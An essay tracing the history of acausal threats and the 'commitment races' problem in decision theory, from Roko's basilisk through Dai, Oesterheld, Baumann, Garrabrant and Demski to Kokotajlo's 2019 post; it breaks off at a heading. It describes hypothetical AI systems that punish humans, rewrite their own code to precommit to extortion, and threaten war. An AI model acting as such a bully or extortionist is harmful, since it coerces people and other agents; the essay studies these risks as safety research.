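The players in Dai's 2009 game could read each other's code and meet in the same tournament. Yudkowsky's advice to refuse logical threats also applied when the victim could only predict the threatener, who might be far away or not yet exist. From 2010, Less Wrong users debated whether such threats could work at all, and researchers concerned with conflict between AI systems later took up the question.

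### How a prediction can carry a threat

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties that have no contact. For example, two agents in distant galaxies might each be able to easily make something the other values. They cannot exchange messages or check whether the other delivers. But if each can accurately predict the other's reasoning, each may find that the other delivers only to partners who deliver, so both deliver. An acausal threat works the same way, except that the victim predicts harm for refusing instead of a reward for helping.

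The Alignment Forum's reference article on the best-known case, *Roko's basilisk*, explains the threat with two agents who live at different times. Alice knows the source code of Bob, who does not exist yet but certainly will. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows what Bob will do if she refuses, so she may pay, although he never sent her a demand.

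The threat is real only if Bob would carry it out. By the time he acts, Alice has either paid or not, and hurting her cannot change that. If Bob follows CDT, he will not use resources to punish her, and Alice can see this in his code. If he follows TDT or UDT, he regards Alice's model of him as a copy of his own reasoning, so his decision also determines what she predicted. Punishing her can then look worthwhile to him for the same reason that a TDT player takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

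How much Bob gains depends on how well Alice can tell what he will do. Let *G* be the value of her payment to him and *C* the cost of punishing her. Suppose she pays with probability *a* if he really would punish her, and with probability *b* if he is bluffing. A Bob who really punishes expects *aG* − (1 − *a*)*C*, and a Bob who bluffs expects *bG*. Being a real punisher is therefore better only if

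(*a* − *b*)*G* > (1 − *a*)*C*.

Suppose *G* = 100 and *C* = 10. If Alice reads Bob perfectly and gives in to real threats, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the condition holds, with 100 on the left and 0 on the right. If she pays half the time but cannot tell a punisher from a bluffer, the left side is 0 and the right side is 5, so Bob should bluff. If she never pays, he would lose 10 and gain nothing. The threatener needs a victim who models him in enough detail to know that he isn't bluffing, and who gives in when she knows this.

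### Roko's post

In July 2010, a Less Wrong user called Roko applied this reasoning to the kind of AI that Yudkowsky wanted someone to build. Yudkowsky had proposed that its goal be "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Roko suggested that such an AI might have precommitted to punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The AI would do so much good that it would want to exist as soon as possible, and the prospect of punishment would make people give more. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, because they had the best chance of mentally simulating the AI. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

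Later retellings often present Roko's post as an appeal for donations. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a post on the same forum, points out that Roko was arguing against building an AI of this kind. When another user said that threats of torture were more likely to produce a mob with pitchforks than more money, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish people who worked on reducing risks.

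Most readers rejected the argument, usually objecting that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did before. This is the CDT answer, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2014 that it doesn't settle the matter. Most theories that allow rational agents to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma also cast doubt on this objection.

He relied more on what the victim would have to know. He thought nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. The AI would also much prefer people to believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. What the AI eventually does can hardly affect a human's guess about a future superintelligence, so *a* and *b* are practically equal. Two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might get round this, just as they might cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But cooperation benefits both of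 them, whereas a victim has no reason to help a blackmailer become believable.

Yudkowsky's angry first reply in 2010 made a further objection, which applies even to a victim who knows the AI's code. He called it obvious that there was an equilibrium in which one engages in every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignores every attempt at acausal blackmail. This was his rule from the year before. If the AI knows that a person ignores such threats, *a* is zero and it has no reason to make one. He added that nobody had yet worked out TDT well enough to prove formally that this equilibrium exists.

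He also deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for several years. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's scenario, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. The ban drew attention to the argument and led outsiders to assume that the forum's users accepted it. It also prevented those users from explaining what they thought was wrong with it.

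### What refusal depends on

Refusing protects Alice only if Bob treats her refusal as fixed when he chooses his policy. The Alignment Forum article recommends a credible precommitment never to give in to blackmail, and compares it to being known for keeping agreements. It also notes that an agent that can bind itself to a promise can bind itself to a costly threat. If Bob commits to punishing without first considering whether Alice would pay, her refusal does not deter him, so he loses 10 and she suffers the harm.

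Roko's critics could reasonably ignore this possibility, since no human could exchange policies with an unbuilt AI. It matters a good deal between two AIs. Dai and Yudkowsky had left this problem unsolved in 2009, when each side in Dai's game wanted its own policy to come logically first. The article concedes that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. Nor has anyone formally shown that a theory like TDT or UDT gives in to blackmail.

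The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to refusal on other grounds in 2018. He was criticising functional decision theory, a successor to TDT under which a blackmail victim should let the damaging secret come out instead of paying. The theory's defenders say that people disposed to do this are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replied that someone who is being blackmailed can no longer choose not to be. Parfit had said much the same about the man who dies over a coconut. The objection is strong for a person already being blackmailed, but weaker for the designers of an AI, because they choose its policy before anyone has threatened it and can still affect whether anyone will.

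### The alien AI that demands 99 per cent

Wei Dai gave a clearer example of extortion in a discussion with Tim Freeman, a contributor who saw less need to replace CDT. They were commenting under *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky had published on 31 January 2008. Their exchange followed a comment that mentions Roko's basilisk, so it took place after July 2010, most likely in 2011.

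According to the post, an AI with access to its own source code can easily precommit. Freeman thought programmers could therefore start with CDT, which he said could be defined in one line of mathematics, and leave the AI to turn itself into a one-boxer. Since he had no idea when Omega might appear, he saw no need to second-guess the AI about when to make the change.

Yudkowsky disagreed. An AI that rewrites itself at seven in the morning will take one box only if Omega looked at its code after seven. If Omega looked earlier, the AI still takes both, because at seven it could no longer affect whether the opaque box was full. He found this ugly, and thought it would have worse consequences when the AI met an alien AI that wanted to cooperate with it or blackmail it. Dai added that CDT can be stated in one line only because it doesn't specify the consequences of a choice, which have to come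 from outside the theory.

Dai described the blackmail case elsewhere in the same comments. Another participant had asked whether it was so bad for an AI to treat the world before its self-modification as unchangeable, and suggested that this might even be safer, since such an AI would not try to influence the past by punishing people as Roko had imagined. Dai answered that it would then be vulnerable to extortion by any AI that was created earlier and could prove its source code. For example, long after taking over its own part of the universe, it might meet alien AIs that had modified themselves to start a war with any CDT-descended AI that did not hand over 99 per cent of its resources, even if the war destroyed both sides.

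To see how the modification could benefit the alien, suppose that each AI has resources worth 100 and that a war would leave both with nothing. The alien made its modification before the CDT-descended AI existed, so the younger AI takes the modification as given and chooses between keeping 1 and keeping 0. It hands over 99, and the alien ends up with 199. The alien can be certain that a CDT-descended AI will give in, but if a target refused, the alien would lose the 100 it already had. The modification is therefore worth making only if the chance that the target gives in is above 100/199, or just over one half.

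Dai thought a UDT-descended AI would be harder to exploit because, when deciding how to respond, it takes into account that the alien's prediction depends on that decision. A policy of refusing may stop the alien from making the modification at all, and then both keep their 100. Dai wrote that the alien "might possibly" compute a low value for threatening a UDT agent, but he was not sure because nobody had fully specified UDT.

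Freeman asked why CDT was special. He argued that the aliens could make the same threat to a descendant of UDT, or to the descendants of an AI that he or Dai had designed. He hoped that any of these would hand over the 99 per cent if the extortionist could prove what its code was and that war would be worse. After Dai's explanation, he accepted that UDT might differ in the way Dai described, but said he needed to work through some examples to understand it fully.

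Freeman pressed harder on how one AI, X, could convince another, Y, that X was running particular source code. The only method he could imagine involved a piece of secure hardware. Y gives the device to X, X lets it watch while X rewrites itself, and then X hands it back. If both of them observed the making of the device, Y can trust its report, and X knows that it isn't a bomb. But this gives Y notice. If Y is a CDT agent, it could turn itself into an agent that refuses extortion at any time before handing over the device. The extortion would work only if X could prove its code without warning Y. Freeman did not know how X could do that, but he acknowledged that this did not show it was impossible.

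Dai answered that Y might produce the proof itself. A sufficiently powerful Y might deduce the laws of physics and the initial conditions of the universe, then simulate everything up to the creation of X and read off X's code. Y's decision procedure might lead it to do this even if it were not curious about X. One commenter objected that Y would still have to find its own place in the simulated universe, so the simulation would add no evidence to what Y already had. Another thought that quantum mechanics ruled the idea out because it makes some events truly random. Dai agreed that he was assuming a universe in which superintelligent AIs would naturally have enough evidence to infer each other's code, and he called this quite plausible but by no means certain.

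If Dai was right, a powerful AI could expose itself to extortion by learning too much, just as Schelling's bargainer could by opening his mail. One commenter said this explained an aversion to knowing in detail what other people are thinking.

Timing decides the outcome in this exchange. The alien wins if it modifies itself before its victim exists, and the CDT agent escapes if it can modify itself before the alien proves anything. Both are moves in a commitment race, and each side has a reason to move early. But the discussion covered only one extortionist and one victim, and focused on which decision theory would protect the victim. The ruinous case needs a second extortionist. Suppose two CDT-descended AIs, each unaware of the other, had both rebuilt themselves to demand 99 per cent from any AI of their kind. When they met, neither could back down, and they would go to war even though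 each had meant only to threaten it.

### Cooperation without contact

Two researchers linked to the group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk took up these ideas before 2019, and both looked for ways agents could avoid hurting each other. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) developed the cooperative side of acausal reasoning. It began with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to the others. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and answering D gives the player who chose it $5. Each player gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons this way, each gets only $5, while each would get $38 if everyone answered C.

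The letter tells the players that the organiser chose them because they think alike. A player who answers C then has some reason to expect more C's from the rest. If her choosing C raises the probability that each of the other nineteen chooses it by *r*, she can expect 38*r* dollars more from them but gives up $5. Cooperating is therefore better when *r* is above about 0.13, so the players needn't be exact copies. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

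Oesterheld thought this reasoning mattered little among people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He applied it instead to the rest of the universe. If the universe is large enough, or there are many universes, other civilisations probably contain agents who reason about such problems as we do but have different values. Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and has already reduced it to a very low level. It could reduce suffering further, for a gain of 1 by its own standards, or create a happy society that produces art and science, worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere, an agent who cares about art may have a world full of interesting things and a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason similarly, each should expect the other to be generous if it is generous itself,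 though neither will ever find out whether the other was.

Oesterheld took from the decision-theory debate the idea that an agent's choice is evidence about, or determines, the choices of similar agents. He also argued for building in updatelessness. Two of Oesterheld's headings contain the phrase "Lack of knowledge is evidential power", which restates as a principle Dai's 2009 worry that an agent can lose its correlation with others by learning too much.

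Oesterheld wrote about the gains from compromise and did not present compromise as a race. Agents that reason alike have little to gain by committing first, since whatever one does the others are likely to do as well. But they still have to agree on how much weight each set of values gets, and a group could try to fix weights that favoured itself before considering what others would accept. Oesterheld proposed that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' values, with weights that give each cooperator equal gains. He also recommended making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory, since they will be better placed than people to work out what distant agents want.

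### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

Tobias Baumann started from the possibility that agents will sometimes make and carry out threats, whatever theory the victim follows. In *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018), he proposed giving an agent an extra, otherwise meaningless goal, so that threateners will target it instead of what the agent's designers care about.

His example was a platinum sphere of one precise diameter. Suppose an AI's designers care about human lives, and an extortionist could demand resources by threatening to kill people. The designers modify the AI so that it also wants to prevent such a sphere from being made, as much as it wants to prevent the deaths. The extortionist can now make the same demand by threatening to make the sphere. If the AI gives in, it loses the same resources as before. If it refuses and the extortionist carries out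 the threat, a sphere is made but nobody dies.

This works only if the extortionist knows about the new goal and believes that the AI really has it. The AI must also respond to threats against the sphere exactly as it would have responded to threats against people. If it were more willing to refuse, the extortionist would go back to threatening people, and if it were more willing to pay, it would attract more extortion. The goal must also not distract the AI from its ordinary work, for instance by making it spend a fortune on preventing people from casting platinum, so something that nobody would otherwise want to make is a good choice.

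Baumann's proposal assumes, like the earlier debates, that a threatener chooses a threat by predicting how the victim will respond, so changing the victim's dispositions changes the threat. Yudkowsky wanted to use this to make threats unprofitable. Baumann's proposal leaves the extortionist as well off as before, so the extortionist has no reason to resist the change. The AI can keep the same policy on paying, so the two sides don't first have to settle which of them treats the other's policy as fixed. Later researchers generalised the approach as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave every party at least as well off.

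Surrogate goals don't remove the reason to commit early. An extortionist who has already committed to harming people unless the AI pays may have no reason to threaten the sphere instead, so the AI has to adopt its new goal and make it known before he commits. Even when threats are deflected to the surrogate goal, two AIs can still rush to commit to incompatible demands, although Baumann's proposal makes the threats they then carry out less harmful.

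## How long to think before fixing a policy: Garrabrant and Demski, 2016 to 2018

Wei Dai's updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before it had observed anything, and the debates about extortion mostly assumed that an AI could find that policy. In practice, working it out takes time, and along the way the AI might discover facts about other agents that it would have been better off not using. So it has to choose how long to reason before it binds itself. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, made this a technical question between 2016 and 2018. Kokotajlo's 2019 post built on their work.

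### Not knowing what follows

Decision theories usually describe an agent that may be unsure about the world but sees at once everything that follows from what it knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to MIRI's research by Demski and Garrabrant, illustrates this with Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but once he does, he knows what every sequence of button presses will lead to. Real agents lack this ability. For example, a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and agents reduce it by computing.

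In September 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities under logical uncertainty. A logical inductor works like a betting market in mathematical claims. A share in the claim "the millionth digit of π is 7" pays $1 if the claim is true, so its price serves as a probability. Simple computer programs trade the shares while a separate process proves more and more theorems. At each stage the inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the prices never came to reflect a pattern that a simple program could detect, that program could keep making money, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

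The longer the process runs, the better its probabilities become. Before it can calculate the millionth digit, an inductor that has run for a while gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10 percent. Once it has the answer, the probability of the correct digit goes to 1 and the others go to 0. In its first few stages, however, the probabilities can be almost anything. The guarantee applies only in the long run and doesn't specify how long an inductor must run before its probabilities are fit to act on.

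### What an agent would turn itself into

Garrabrant applied this to updatelessness in *Updatelessness and Son of X*, a short post that GreaterWrong (2016), a mirror of the forum, dates to 4 November 2016. An agent can easily choose a policy in advance for ordinary observations. If Omega tosses a coin, the agent can choose a response to heads and a response to tails before it looks. But suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of π and asks for $100 if the digit is even. The agent may calculate the digit itself while working out the best policy, so nobody can withhold the result from it.

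Garrabrant proposed a strict limit on computation for the part of the agent that chooses the policy. That part treats any fact it can't calculate within the limit as a future observation, and decides in advance how to respond to each possible result. Such a policy amounts to a program. For example, "pay if the digit is even" is a program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is even. A logically updateless agent therefore uses limited computation to choose which program it will run when it has more.

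Decision theorists already had an informal name for the result of such a choice. "Son of CDT" is the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into if it could, such as one that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and "son of X" is the same idea for any agent X. Garrabrant found the notion unsatisfying because one can't reason directly about what X will do, only about what X will become, which is usually harder to understand. He also thought that anyone with a good reason to want the son of X would probably have described it without mentioning X. But he concluded that, for an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, the son of X and the logically updateless version of X are the same.

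An AI that can edit its own code doesn't need its designers to make it updateless. If it rewrites itself early, it fixes how it will respond to everything it has yet to work out. In a later post, *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant grouped the early AI's problem of directing its later self with the problem people face in directing an AI more powerful than they are. In both cases, a limited agent starts out in control because it designs the stronger one, then has trouble keeping control.

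One commenter on the 2016 post doubted that this was urgent. He argued that if people trust X's decisions, they should also trust its decision to replace itself, and if they don't trust X, they are in trouble anyway. He thought it much more pressing to find out how to make an AI's learning and search processes safe. His argument is fair for an AI on its own but weaker if there are other agents around, because X may then have a reason to replace itself before it has thought enough to do it well.

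### Dai's arms race

Dai pointed this out in a comment under the post. He had proposed something similar on a private mailing list in January 2011, and later reposted it on Less Wrong in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. UDT2 chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so.

Dai designed UDT2 for the problem he had raised in 2009, in which a powerful agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma simulates a weaker opponent, knows its move for certain and so defects. Under UDT2, the weaker agent can turn itself into a program, K, that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turned themselves into K before a deadline. The stronger agent may still discover this by simulation, but it then learns that the weaker agent will defect unless both become K. It therefore becomes K too, and both cooperate.

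Dai had already found cases where the time a player spends thinking affects the outcome. In one version of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates the player for 10^100 steps and fills the opaque box only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The player has 10^200 free steps, but if she uses them all, she finds the box empty even if she decides to take only that box. In another version, Omega puts $1 million in every one of a million boxes except the one it predicts the player will choose. Here the player wants to be hard to predict, so a quick, simple decision is the worst kind. These cases show that neither "think more" nor "think less" works as a general rule.

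In his 2016 comment, Dai described the difficulty of choosing how long an AI should spend on its first decision. An AI given too little time will have noisy probabilities and may decide on something terrible, but one given too much will have taken account of too many logical facts and will lose when it bargains with agents it can predict but not communicate with. If several groups are building AIs, each has an incentive to give its own AI less time than would otherwise be best. That AI would then commit sooner and avoid learning about the other AIs' commitments, and with luck the others would learn about its own. Dai called this a costly arms race that he wanted to avoid but didn't know how to.

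This is the commitment races problem without the name, nearly three years before Kokotajlo's post. Another participant came close to describing the crash such a race can end in, warning that agents free to hand over to any successor might end up in self-sustaining blackmail that hurt everyone. He suggested limiting the kinds of successor they could choose. Dai doubted that this would help much, since an agent could still build another agent as an ordinary action and give it all its resources.

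Garrabrant replied that he planned to leave the thinking time as an adjustable setting, the stage of a logical inductor at which the agent chooses. He hoped to prove that the agent does well if the setting is high enough and the problems are far enough along in the sequence. He accepted that this didn't solve the problem, but thought it might show what a solution would achieve.

### Policy selection

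Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, published on 1 December, turned this into an algorithm. The agent will eventually run a logical inductor to some late stage *n*. It first stops at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), and uses the probabilities it has there to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor on to stage *n* and lets the policy determine what to do with the better probabilities. Leaving out some technicalities, the rule is

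chosen policy = the *p* with the highest E<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub>[utility, given that the agent's policy is *p*]

action = *p*(P<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here E<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub> is an expectation taken with the early probabilities, and P<sub>*n*</sub> is all the probabilities at the late stage. Demski gave the logarithm as an example of a suitable *f*. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that will run for a million stages would choose its policy at about the twentieth stage.

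The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random, to learn what happens under policies it would not normally choose. Demski had explained in an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*, why it helps if others can foresee these choices. An agent that experiments only in ways nobody can foresee learns only what happens when it surprises others, but in Newcomb's problem it needs to know what happens when others predict its choice. If the random choice depends only on the early stage, the agent can't foresee it at that stage, but others who have computed for longer can.

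In the case of Omega and the digit of π, an agent using policy selection pays the $100 if the digit is too hard to calculate by stage *f*(*n*). At that stage the digit is like a coin that Omega has yet to toss, so paying is the better policy. If the agent can calculate the digit by then, it already knows that it would lose and refuses. A slower-growing *f* makes the agent choose earlier, so it pays in more cases, but it chooses using cruder probabilities. Demski regarded this as a trade-off and said that policy selection gave no guidance on how to make it.

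Policy selection also resists a kind of trick blackmail. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if and only if exactly one of two things will happen: a rare disaster, or the agent paying. Suppose the disaster has a 1 per cent chance. If the agent's policy is to pay, it receives the letter and pays in the 99 per cent of cases with no disaster. If its policy is to refuse, the letter arrives only when the disaster is coming anyway. The chance of disaster is the same under both policies, so the agent chooses to refuse.

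Demski thought the algorithm failed on a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as a random experiment. He sketched a proof that the agent eventually comes to believe that crossing always leads to an explosion, however slowly *f* grows. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted the proof, and Demski said he had not checked it in detail.

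### The predictor that the agent can simulate

Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem Dai credited to the philosopher Gary Drescher, shows most clearly why an agent might want to choose early. It is Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in the clear box and a possible $1,000,000 in the opaque one, except that the player has much more computing power than the predictor and can work out exactly what the predictor did.

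Suppose the predictor runs its inductor for 1,000 stages and the agent runs its own for 1,000,000. An agent that chooses at the end has already calculated what is in the opaque box, and it takes both boxes because that always gets it another $1,000. The predictor can't simulate a million stages, but it can learn from smaller cases that agents of this kind always take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

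Now suppose the agent fixes its policy at stage 100. It hasn't yet calculated the predictor's answer, but its inductor has run long enough to give a 99 per cent chance that the forecast will match whatever policy it picks. Taking one box then looks far better, so the agent adopts that policy. The predictor has time to repeat those 100 stages, so it sees which policy the agent chose and fills the box. By stage 1,000,000 the agent knows that the box is full and that taking both would add $1,000, but it keeps to its policy and gets $1,000,000.

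If the agent chooses at stage 5, its probabilities may be nonsense. Suppose it assigns only a 30 per cent chance to the predictor being right. The agent then expects $300,000 from taking one box and $701,000 from taking both, so it commits to taking both. The predictor foresees this too. The stage numbers and probabilities in the table are only illustrations.

| Policy fixed at stage | What the agent thinks at that stage | Value of one box | Value of both | What it gets |
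|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The forecast is right with 30% probability | $300,000 | $701,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | The forecast is right with 99% probability | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5,000 | The opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent therefore has to choose after its probabilities have become sensible but before it can work out the predictor's answer. In the discussion under *Predictable Exploration*, one participant argued that no such period exists for an older kind of agent that reasons only by proof, if the predictor uses stronger axioms than the agent. By the time the agent could see that the predictor's forecasts are sound, it would be too late for the predictor to prove what the agent will do. A logical inductor can come to trust a stronger system without proving it sound, so an agent that uses one quite likely has a suitable period.

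Demski showed that the agent converges on taking one box if *f*(*n*) stays small enough compared with the number of stages the predictor runs. Choosing *f* therefore requires some idea of how powerful the predictor is. If there are several predictors of different strengths, the agent has to choose its policy before it could simulate the weakest one that matters, when its probabilities may not yet be sensible.

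### Two agents that both choose early

Demski said less about what happens when two policy-selecting agents meet. For the Prisoner's Dilemma he suggested a policy he called NicerBot, which cooperates with slightly higher probability than it assigns to the other player cooperating. Two NicerBots push each other towards full cooperation. He admitted that this isn't stable, because each would gain by being slightly less generous. He also said that the situation would probably change dramatically if the agents had different versions of *f*, and that he was curious what the game theory would look like.

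Dai's comment suggests an answer for Chicken. Suppose Anna and Ben each send an AI to drive for them. Anna's AI fixes its policy at stage 100 and Ben's at stage 1,000. Ben's AI can work out that Anna's will drive straight, so it swerves. Next time, Ben sets his AI to fix its policy at stage 50, and Anna responds by setting hers to stage 25. Each move to an earlier stage helps only until the other person responds, and before long both AIs fix their policies at a stage where their probabilities are close to arbitrary. If they do so at about the same stage, neither has predicted the other, and both may drive straight.

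A comment under *Predictable Exploration* gave the general reason for choosing early: "You place yourself upstream of more things if you think less before deciding." An agent that chooses early can still put off the rest of the decision, while one that has already thought for a long time can't go back. Demski's post had also recommended making decisions at the earliest stage where the agent can make them sensibly, though he added that it wasn't clear what "sensible" should mean.

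Demski (2018) called this kind of order "logical time" in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*. He credited an earlier post by Garrabrant with mentioning the idea, and said that the term had come up in a conference call. He meant it as an aid to intuition and did not want anyone to try to define it formally. One event is later than another in logical time if it depends on how the other turned out. For example, a chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and moves something else. Her actual game is later in logical time than the imagined one.

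Agents that try to predict each other are competing to be later in logical time. Demski warned that this isn't always wise, since in games like Chicken an agent in a sense wants to be earlier. In a comment on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), another user applied the idea to updateless agents, saying that such an agent commits to a policy early in logical time when doing so is advantageous, so that even predictors with little computing power will know what it will do.

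The title of Demski's post refers to a further consequence. An agent can learn how to play a game by looking at simpler versions of it, including the same game between the same players after less thinking. A single game then resembles a long series, and players can use strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This could help two agents cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once. But almost any outcome can be stable in a long series, including very bad ones, because each player is teaching the other as well as learning. In reply to a comment, Demski described a player in Chicken who learns to drive straight every time by checking whether this teaches the other player to swerve. Two players who both learned this way would crash many times before either gave up.

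### Why there is no general rule for when to stop

For every fact it might calculate, an agent can either use the fact to choose its policy or choose in advance how it will respond to the fact. It should use a fact such as "this predictor is usually right", because without it the policy will probably be foolish. It should choose its response in advance if the fact depends on that response, as the contents of the opaque box and the other driver's decision to go straight do. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to know what the fact is about and whether anybody's choice depends on how the agent would react to it. Finding that out takes computation, which may reveal the fact itself. The agent has to guess if it sorts the facts before doing this computation, but if it waits, it may learn a fact that it should have chosen its response to in advance.

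Commenting on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for problems of this kind at the very beginning and immediately decide how to handle them. Demski replied that the inductor's first probabilities wouldn't be good enough to recognise the problems. He also doubted that information divides neatly into what an agent wants to use and what it wants to ignore, so he had the agent choose a whole policy, which can respond differently to each piece of information. But the agent still has to choose the policy at some point.

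The AI researcher Richard Ngo later asked why the agent shouldn't use a still earlier stage to decide how to choose the policy. Demski thought it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about, because an agent that uses too much information may miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents like itself, while one that uses too little may give up control to beings that people don't think exist but that it hasn't yet ruled out. One of Demski's test cases even required an agent to choose its policy before it knew whether it existed. Martín Soto, who later worked with Demski on the problem, went further and argued that the problem has no general solution.

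Demski called the method "a dirty trick", useful because it handled more problems cleanly than any other trick he knew. At the end of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he asked whether there was a principled way to avoid choosing so early that the choice is chaotic or so late that what the agent has learned spoils it. He thought it would be surprising if there were, but also surprising if there were nothing formal to say about the question. He was also dissatisfied that the agent can't reconsider its chosen policy unless that policy happens to allow it. He wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to replace itself with a different kind of agent. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took up related questions in *Understanding Trust*, which sketched conditions, for several versions of UDT, under which agents keep their properties over time.

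### What the 2019 post took from this work

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo wrote that real agents can't know every logical consequence, so they have to decide how much time to spend thinking about things like game theory and the outputs of other programs before they make commitments. He said that Garrabrant, Dai and Demski had already described the problem, but he didn't give the titles of their work.

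Kokotajlo's original date for the discussion, 2016, fits Garrabrant's post and Dai's comment under it. The comment is probably the most important source, because Garrabrant's post is about a single agent and doesn't mention a race. It is less clear which of Demski's writings Kokotajlo had in mind. A list of posts that link to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* includes several from 2018 and 2019, but not Kokotajlo's. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* is closer to his subject, since it mentions wanting to be earlier in Chicken. Kokotajlo also thanked Demski and Dai for conversations, so he may have got some of these ideas from them directly.

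## The 2019 post that named the problem

On 22 August 2019, the participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme spent a day writing up their ideas for the Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) collects more than thirty of the resulting posts, including two by Daniel Kokotajlo. In one, he argued that a single group could gain a decisive advantage even if AI advanced gradually. The other was *The Commitment Races problem*. Both appear among the highlights in MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019).

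The post is short and informal. Kokotajlo described its claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and he expected to write a much better version once he had heard people's reactions. The argument is easier to check in numbered steps:

1. Some agents choose their actions entirely by expected consequences. Kokotajlo called them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual, because they don't care how their present options came about.
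2. These agents are bullies. They will threaten anyone who they think might give in and won't retaliate.
3. They are also cowards. They adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, so they give in to a credible threat unless this would do too much harm to their reputation.
4. When two such agents deal with each other, the one that commits first can therefore largely control the one that commits later.
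5. "First" and "later" refer to the order in which each agent learns things and makes choices, and not to the clock.
6. An agent makes a great many commitments at once by going updateless, so it has a strong incentive to do this early, before it has thought for long.
7. Two agents can therefore commit in ignorance of each other, and some pairs of commitments lock in a disaster for everyone.
8. People who build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, and let it modify itself may be creating this situation.

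### Bullies and cowards

Most of the argument depends on the definition of a consequentialist. Suppose a driver finds rocks across the road. She can pay a man $50 to clear them or take a detour that costs her $200. If a landslide put the rocks there, she should pay. If the man rolled them there, a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense still pays, because the options still cost $50 and $200. She refuses only if paying has further bad consequences, such as the man blocking the road again tomorrow. Many people would refuse just because he had no right to block it. They treat the history of the choice as a reason in itself, so they fall outside the definition.

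Kokotajlo wanted to avoid the looser usage in which obeying the moral law counts as a consequence of an act, because that would make everyone a consequentialist. He admitted that his definition of "consequentialist" was still somewhat fuzzy. It covers an agent that follows CDT, but not Parfit's threat-ignorer.

The definition restricts how an agent chooses but not what it wants. An AI that cared only about saving lives could be a consequentialist of this kind. It would pay a kidnapper if that saved the hostage at an acceptable price, and it would threaten others if it expected this to save lives overall. Giving an AI good values therefore doesn't solve the problem and may make its consequences worse. Kokotajlo worried about an AI that shares human values and gets into fights with other value systems across the multiverse. In that case, he wrote, people would wish they had built a paperclip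 maximizer instead. He didn't explain why, but the likely reason is that an enemy would hurt a paperclip maximizer by destroying paperclips and would hurt an AI that cares about people by harming people. Baumann had proposed surrogate goals in 2018 to deal with much the same danger.

In ordinary life, reputation protects even a consequentialist. Suppose a schoolboy's lunch money is $5 and a beating is as bad for him as losing $30. If the bully will never come back, the boy should pay. If the bully will come back every day until the boy refuses once, he should refuse if he expects to lose the money on seven or more days otherwise. Kokotajlo thought this protection could fail if the stakes were high enough or reputation counted for little. For example, a bully who could credibly threaten to kill the boy would get the lunch money every day.

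Kokotajlo also gave an example from a board game he had played the week before. His friend Lukas told him, roughly, that if he made a certain move, Lukas was committed to making him lose. Kokotajlo wrote that people in rationalist circles, the community around Less Wrong, find this sort of thing normal and fun. He suspected that most other people would consider it unsportsmanlike or even bullying, and would think him a coward if he complied. He didn't comply, though a consequentialist that believed Lukas and cared only about that one game would have.

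A commitment race can start only if there are both bullies and cowards. A threat benefits a bully only if the other side gives in, so a bully that expected to meet no cowards would have no reason to commit early. The argument therefore requires agents to be consequentialists and to expect many of the agents they deal with to be consequentialists too.

### Who goes first

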